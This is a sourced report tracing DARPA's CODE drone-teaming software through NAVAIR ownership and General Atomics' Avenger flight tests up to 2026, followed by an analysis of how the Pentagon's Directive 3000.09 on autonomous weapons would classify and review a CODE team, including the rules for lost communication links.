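DARPA develops prototypes and leaves the armed services to turn them into equipment. CODE went to Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which develops, buys and maintains the Navy's aircraft. NAVAIR took full ownership of the software later in 2019, according to The War Zone's *General Atomics Avenger Drone Flew An Autonomous Air-To-Air Mission*.

The handover included the repository of algorithms the program had tested. Because the government owned the code, NAVAIR could pass it to others. Stephen Kracinovich, who directed autonomy strategy at NAVAIR's aircraft center, said NAVAIR wanted to make the capabilities available throughout the Defense Department. If the Army wanted CODE, for instance, NAVAIR would supply the software and a development environment with security arrangements already in place. The center also had staff who had worked with the system and could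 help install it.

Ledé, by then the technical advisor for autonomy at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), said CODE would be easy to move to another manned or unmanned aircraft, or even a ground vehicle. Shephard Media's *The future of DARPA's CODE* reported strong interest from the military and industry after the Yuma tests. Even so, no service seems to have announced that it put CODE into an operational drone or missile. The best-documented later flights were a manufacturer's experiments.

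### CODE on the Avenger

General Atomics Aeronautical Systems (GA-ASI), which makes the Predator and Reaper drones, installed CODE on its jet-powered Avenger (MQ-20). GA-ASI (2020) reported that CODE steered the Avenger for more than two hours on 28 October 2020 without the usual input from a pilot. The jet flew in a team with five virtual aircraft.

DARPA had designed CODE to attack targets on land and at sea. GA-ASI wrote new behaviors for it so that up to six aircraft could search together for other aircraft. An operator set the objectives on a small commercial computer, and a radio network carried them to the team in the message format of Link 16, a data link that US and allied fighters use. CODE then coordinated the search. GA-ASI did not report any simulated attack, but The War Zone pointed out that on a real mission such a team could pass on what it found or engage the threats itself.

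The flight showed that CODE could control an aircraft much faster than a Tigershark, and that another company could extend it without DARPA's help. It added little evidence about teamwork because only one real aircraft flew.

In 2022 GA-ASI began using CODE with AI pilots it had trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a score for its results. On 12 September one of them flew the Avenger for nearly 30 minutes, changing course to chase or avoid other aircraft whose positions came from a Lockheed Martin infrared sensor network. According to GA-ASI's *Live Fused Tracks for Lockheed Martin Embedded IRST Dynamically Updated Flight Path* (2022), CODE and the Air Force's Open Mission Systems standard let the AI pilot and the sensor network communicate.

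On 17 November that year, the Avenger shared infrared observations with a Sabreliner business jet that stood in for a fighter, while two F-5 fighters carried the same type of sensor. Five simulated Avengers joined them, and GA-ASI again used CODE to connect the sensor to the autonomy software (GA-ASI, 2022). On 14 December, the company flew three missions with AI pilots. One program steered the real jet around threats, others flew a real and a virtual Avenger in pursuit of a target, and another chose between courses of action. GA-ASI (2023) wrote that operators selected these programs in flight and that CODE connected them to the simulation.

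On this description, GA-ASI's newer programs made the tactical decisions in the December flights, and CODE passed information between them and the rest of the system. DARPA's work on open architectures may therefore have stayed in use longer than its tactics. The announcement of those flights is the last known one in which GA-ASI named CODE.

### Does the 2026 software descend from CODE?

GA-ASI has kept flying government autonomy software on the Avenger, and some of the flights resemble what DARPA wanted from CODE. But the 2026 software probably does not descend from CODE. No public document connects the two, and the best-documented line of development leads back to a separate Air Force program.

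A GA-ASI flight on 2 November 2023 may well have used CODE, which NAVAIR owned and GA-ASI had flown less than a year earlier. GA-ASI enhanced what it called a "government-furnished autonomy core" and used it to go through the whole strike sequence with a mix of real and simulated participants (GA-ASI, 2024). Scientific Systems Company, one of CODE's six supporting companies, supplied the program for a defensive air patrol. A NAVAIR team called ARCANE supplied one for flying in formation, and GA-ASI's own program matched weapons to targets. The operator could activate these skills "like play calls".

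But the Air Force had its own government-owned autonomy core, from a program called Skyborg. In October 2021 the Air Force flew two real Avengers at once, which exchanged messages to coordinate their flight, according to AFRL's *SKYBORG*. Trimble reported in *AFRL Taps Leidos To Adapt Sea Hunter Autonomy For Skyborg* that AFRL had hired Leidos to adapt the software of Sea Hunter, an unmanned Navy ship. Leidos had worked on CODE's first phase and Ledé had moved to AFRL, so they may have brought some ideas from CODE, although Skyborg's software had a different origin.

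Skyborg led into the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, through which the Air Force is developing unmanned jets to fly with its fighters. The program uses the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* describes A-GRA as the work of a consortium that includes the Air Force, and says it covers both interfaces and reference code. Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* announced that the Air Force had published the standard. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* says the standard is meant to let the services move autonomy software between aircraft and replace one company's program with another's. Two programs can follow such a standard without sharing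 code. DARPA wanted much the same from CODE's open architecture, so similarities between the two designs do not prove a common origin.

GA-ASI's flights from 2025 onward are part of this Air Force effort. According to Mackenzie (2025), in *MQ-20 Avenger® UCAV Demonstrates Autonomous Flight Capabilities*, the Avenger flew with government software for air-to-air combat at Edwards Air Force Base in February 2025, and GA-ASI thanked the Air Force's 309th Software Engineering Group for its support. That June, GA-ASI (2025) reported that the jet had intercepted two real aircraft and fired a simulated missile. During the flight, it switched from the government's software to Hivemind, a Shield AI product.

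In January 2026 GA-ASI (2026) reported that the Avenger had tracked a piloted aircraft with an infrared sensor, calculated how to intercept it and simulated a shot "without human intervention". The next month GA-ASI (2026) announced a test in which an F-22 pilot sent the Avenger commands to patrol and to engage airborne threats. On 24 February the Avenger estimated the range of other aircraft from infrared alone, and GA-ASI (2026) named the government software as the Autonomy Start Kit, which the company had used to build its own product, TacACE. In May the pilot of an F-35 on the ground directed the Avenger by satellite, and the 309th took part again. By then GA-ASI (2026) described TacACE as based on the government's reference architecture.

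GA-ASI's names for the government software changed along the way:

| Avenger flights | Name of the government software |
|---|---|
| October 2020 to December 2022 | CODE autonomy engine |
| November 2023 | Government-furnished autonomy core |
| February 2025 | Government reference autonomy stack |
| June 2025 and early 2026 | Government reference autonomy software |
| 24 February 2026 | Autonomy Start Kit |
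| Navy demonstration planned for 2026 | Government Reference Implementation |

If CODE survives anywhere, it is most likely in the Navy. In April 2026 NAVAIR chose GA-ASI for a project on planning missions for autonomous aircraft. GA-ASI (2026) said the project would let people configure rules of engagement and "AI decision thresholds", which resemble the mission rules that CODE's users were to set before a flight. The Navy and GA-ASI flew the Avenger in a demonstration of such planning on 10 September near Palmdale, California, as Seapower's *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026) reported. Ryan (2026) wrote in *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* that the demonstration connected human mission planning directly to autonomous flight.

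Yet the Navy's public descriptions do not link its later autonomy software to CODE either. The budget text in HigherGov's *Architect & Cap for Autonomy in Nav Enter* describes ARCANE as an extension of the Common Control System, another Navy software effort, and does not mention CODE. The Navy used Shield AI's Hivemind for recent autonomous flights with its BQM-177A target drones (NAVAIR, 2026). Parts of CODE could still be in the government's reference code or GA-ASI's TacACE, since GA-ASI worked with CODE for at least two years. Outsiders cannot check because the Navy has not published CODE's source code.

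## Who decides to fire: the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, 2012–2026

If a US service put CODE into an armed drone or a missile, Directive 3000.09 would determine who had to approve the weapon. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It sorts weapons mainly by whether a person selects the targets. Some classes can go through the ordinary process for buying weapons, and the rest need approval from three senior officials.

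The Department of Defense's original *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) predates CODE by more than a year. A May 2017 amendment updated only titles and references, so the 2012 rules still applied during the Yuma tests. The department replaced the 2012 version with a new *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) in January 2023.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both versions require designers to build weapons that let the people in charge of them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force, but neither defines "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how a military uses the weapon. A ship's crew with ten seconds to stop a missile cannot approve every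 shot, while a commander whose drones spend two hours looking for a launcher probably could.

A commander who knows how a weapon behaves also exercises some judgment by choosing when and where to release it, even if nobody can communicate with it afterward. Many of the states that want "meaningful human control" would not accept this as enough.

The 2012 directive exempted three classes of weapon from special review:

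- semi-autonomous weapons;
- autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if a human supervises them and they do not select people as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

A weapon counts as supervised if its operators can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

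The 2023 version widened the second class, so the weapon no longer has to be aboard the ship or at the base it protects. It also added a class for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. This new class is not limited to sudden or overwhelming attacks, as Paul Scharre noted in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive and is now at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

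The new exempt class could cover a team like CODE's when it defends its own aircraft. But the exemption would hardly apply once the team loses its link to the commander, who could then no longer stop an attack.

All other autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before "formal development" and again before "fielding". In 2012 the reviewers were the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Since 2023 the vice chairman has replaced the chairman as a reviewer, and the under secretaries for research and for acquisition have each handled one of the two stages.

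The reviewers check whether the design leaves room for human judgment, whether the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and whether its developers have accounted for risks to anything other than the target. They also look at safety, testing and legality. The limit on area was added in 2023. According to Scharre, it means the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon with no limits on time or area.

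In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Under the 2012 version, the three reviewers could jointly request a waiver, but now any one of them can request it.

### What changed about lost links

The 2012 directive included a requirement that fits CODE almost exactly. Semi-autonomous weapons aboard unmanned platforms had to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would engage only targets that an authorized human operator had already selected.

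The rule was a condition for avoiding the senior review. A service that wanted a drone that would choose new targets could still ask the three officials for approval. The rule did not require a jammed drone to hold fire or fly home.

That sentence is missing from the 2023 version. The Pentagon does not seem to have explained why, and Scharre, who commented only on the changes he thought most significant, did not mention it.

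In most cases the omission probably makes little difference. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from review only if it has no mode intended for autonomous operation. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when jammed has such a mode, so it is not exempt.

However, the old sentence protected better against mistakes. It required designers to plan specifically for a lost link, whatever they intended the weapon to do. The 2023 version gives them a general duty to reduce failures, including those caused by jamming, to "acceptable levels". Under both versions, a weapon that cannot finish an attack as its commander intended must break off the attack or get further input from an operator, so a weapon with no link must break off.

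### The directive applied to a CODE team

The Pentagon has not published a classification of CODE. The classes in this table are an unofficial analysis based on the directive's definitions.

| Situation | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The link works and the commander approves a target | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| The link is lost and the team attacks a target the commander chose beforehand | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
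| The link is lost and the team attacks a pop-up target | Autonomous | Required, except for attacks such as jamming |

While the link works, the software may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shots, provided that a person decides what to attack. The person can select one target or a "specific target group", which the 2023 version defines as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks. A type of target does not qualify. The weapon is semi-autonomous if the commander approves an attack on four launchers at a crossroads, but autonomous if the commander approves attacks on any launcher in the valley, even with a perfect link. It is also autonomous if the software will attack without approval unless the commander objects.

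A team of drones may lose its link after the commander has chosen a target. If defenders then shoot down the drone assigned to that target and another drone takes over, the team is still attacking something a person selected. An attack is harder to classify if the target has moved. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm to attack a particular tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the swarm may now look for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

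After 20 minutes, a tank moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 13 km of its starting point, an area of more than 500 square kilometers that might well contain other tanks. The directive classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if their users rely on tactics that maximize the chance that only selected targets are in view when the missile's sensor switches on. Such tactics could plausibly work for a missile that searches for the last few seconds of its flight, but much less plausibly for a drone team that searches for an hour. DARPA wanted CODE to pursue moving targets, so this problem would come up often.

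**If the link is lost and a pop-up target appears,** the software has to select the target itself. Passing the target to another drone does not avoid the rule, because the directive defines an operator as a person. A weapon need not be sophisticated to meet the directive's definition of autonomous. Just Security points out that Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and attacks radars, arguably met it.

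DARPA planned to demonstrate jamming as well as strikes with CODE. Under the exemption for non-lethal force, a cut-off team might not need senior approval to jam a pop-up radar, but it would need that approval to destroy the radar.

The officials review weapons, not individual attacks. Under the 2023 version, a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs their approval even if its users plan to keep it in the semi-autonomous mode. So if CODE's approval setting had an option that let the software attack new targets without permission, and the designers intended people to use it, the whole system would need a review.

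Commanders also need specific approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way that would require a review. That should prevent a unit from changing the setting during a war without approval, though outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

### Why CODE needed no senior review

The 2018 tests included simulated attacks on pop-up targets, but they did not require a senior Pentagon review beforehand, because DARPA was doing research and the first review comes before formal development. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who led the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, has also said that the review does not cover science and technology work, the Pentagon's term for research and demonstration before a service starts a program to buy a weapon.

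According to Scharre, the 2012 directive defined neither "formal development" nor "fielding", so in 2018 this boundary depended on the ordinary meaning of those terms. The 2023 version defines both. For major programs, formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review at the end of the phase in which engineers mature the technology and reduce its risks. Fielding means making a weapon available for operations, and the definition explicitly excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

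Lockheed Martin prepared a preliminary design for CODE under a DARPA research contract. That was not the same as completing this review in a weapons program.

The rest of the directive was relevant to DARPA because it covers the design and testing of weapons by all defense agencies. If CODE counted as part of a weapon system, the requirement for human judgment applied from the beginning. It is less clear whether the directive covered the test flights themselves, because it excludes unarmed drones and the attacks at Yuma were simulated.

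The review would matter once a military service developed CODE further. DARPA designed the software to upgrade existing aircraft and missiles. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's rule explicitly covers autonomous weapons made by modifying non-autonomous ones, so a service could not avoid the review by arguing that it had only updated the software.

An approved weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change beyond what the earlier approval covered. CODE was meant to let users create new plays easily. A new search pattern would presumably not need another review, but a play for attacking a new kind of target might.

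### Scharre's interview with Bradford Tousley

In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre describes asking Bradford Tousley, then head of DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, which ran CODE, who would decide to fire. Tousley told him that the final decision would stay with humans, but that the rules of engagement would determine whether a person had to approve each target. Tousley was most worried about testing.

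The first two answers are compatible only if "the final decision" can mean something broader than approving each target. Under strict rules of engagement, a human would authorize every attack, while under looser ones the human might decide only to send the team into an area and let it attack certain kinds of target. The looser rules might be lawful, but a weapon used that way would not count as semi-autonomous. Tousley was probably describing software that could support either arrangement, with the choice left to the forces that used it.

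His answer is useful evidence of what DARPA intended, since he was responsible for the office. It did not bind the Navy, which now owns CODE.

His concern about testing is easy to understand. If each of six aircraft may or may not have a working link and may or may not have GPS, there are 4,096 combinations, even before testers add targets or lose an aircraft. The directive requires testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and to test again after changes to a weapon's software. They cannot try every combination, so the officials would have to rely heavily on simulation and judge how far to trust it.

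### Criticism of the directive

Mark Gubrud, the physicist who proposed keeping records of human decisions, objected in his 2015 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the "semi-autonomous" category covers weapons that in practice act on their own. A missile may fly for many minutes, search an area and identify one of the objects it detects as the one its operator meant. The directive treats the operator's earlier choice as the selection of the target. Gubrud thought that recognizing the target was also a decision, and that a person should make it.

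The 2023 definition of a specific target group meets part of this objection. An operator can no longer select every tank of a certain model and call the weapon semi-autonomous. Scharre considers this the revision's most significant clarification, because the term had caused considerable confusion. But the definition limits only what a person may select. It does not set how sure the software must be that it has found the right object, which was Gubrud's point.

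Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. It also cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was then known to have gone through the senior review. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic, which worked with Human Rights Watch on the critique, thought the directive could make it easier to develop such weapons. Experts interviewed for Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) agreed that the directive did not forbid developing or deploying them.

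Horowitz told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense, and that it clarified the rules for people inside and outside the Pentagon.

Scharre's comments suggest the old version needed clarifying because developers could not easily tell whether a weapon needed a review or where to request one, and the process for buying weapons did not require them to ask. The 2023 version created a working group to advise them. Developers whose weapons fall into an exempt class must now document the exemption.

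This reasonably answers the complaint that nobody used the review. It may also confirm the critics' fear, since a clear route to approval helps developers as well as reviewers. Human Rights Watch wanted binding international limits, which a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive does not provide.

The directive requires human judgment over the use of force, but US policy does not require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. In May 2025 Horowitz criticized the belief that it does, a mistake common among the directive's supporters as well as its opponents. The senior officials can approve a weapon that selects its own targets. If they approved one with CODE aboard, it could attack a pop-up target without a link and still comply with Pentagon policy.

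It is not publicly known whether they have ever approved an offensive weapon of this kind. According to Just Security, there were no known reports that the United States had deployed one, but also no known direct official statement that it had not.

### The 2026 order to update the directive

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates to 5 June. The secretary of war, as the administration calls the defense secretary, had 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and was then to review it every year.

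The order came a few months after the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Nguyen and Horowitz noted in an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations that the memorandum places accountability for military AI within the chain of command, not with outside regulators. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* connected the debate over the directive to the military's recent use of AI in large operations in Venezuela and Iran.

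Just Security argued in July that the directive needed tighter definitions, especially of "specific target group", but not a complete overhaul. CSIS, a Washington think tank, proposed a broader change, which was to treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

That would suit CODE better than the current approach, because one drone may detect a target, the team's software may assign it, and another company's missile may hit it. If officials examined only the missile, they would miss the part that chose the target. Congress was also considering new rules, which a Senate committee approved, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

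The memorandum gives little indication of how the new directive should treat a lost link. It requires AI adopted by national security agencies to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". A strict reading would rule out any weapon its commander cannot contact, including one attacking a target chosen beforehand. The words "as needed" allow a looser reading, and the memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI.

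The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive or announced a delay by early December 2026, so the 2023 version is the latest available to the public.
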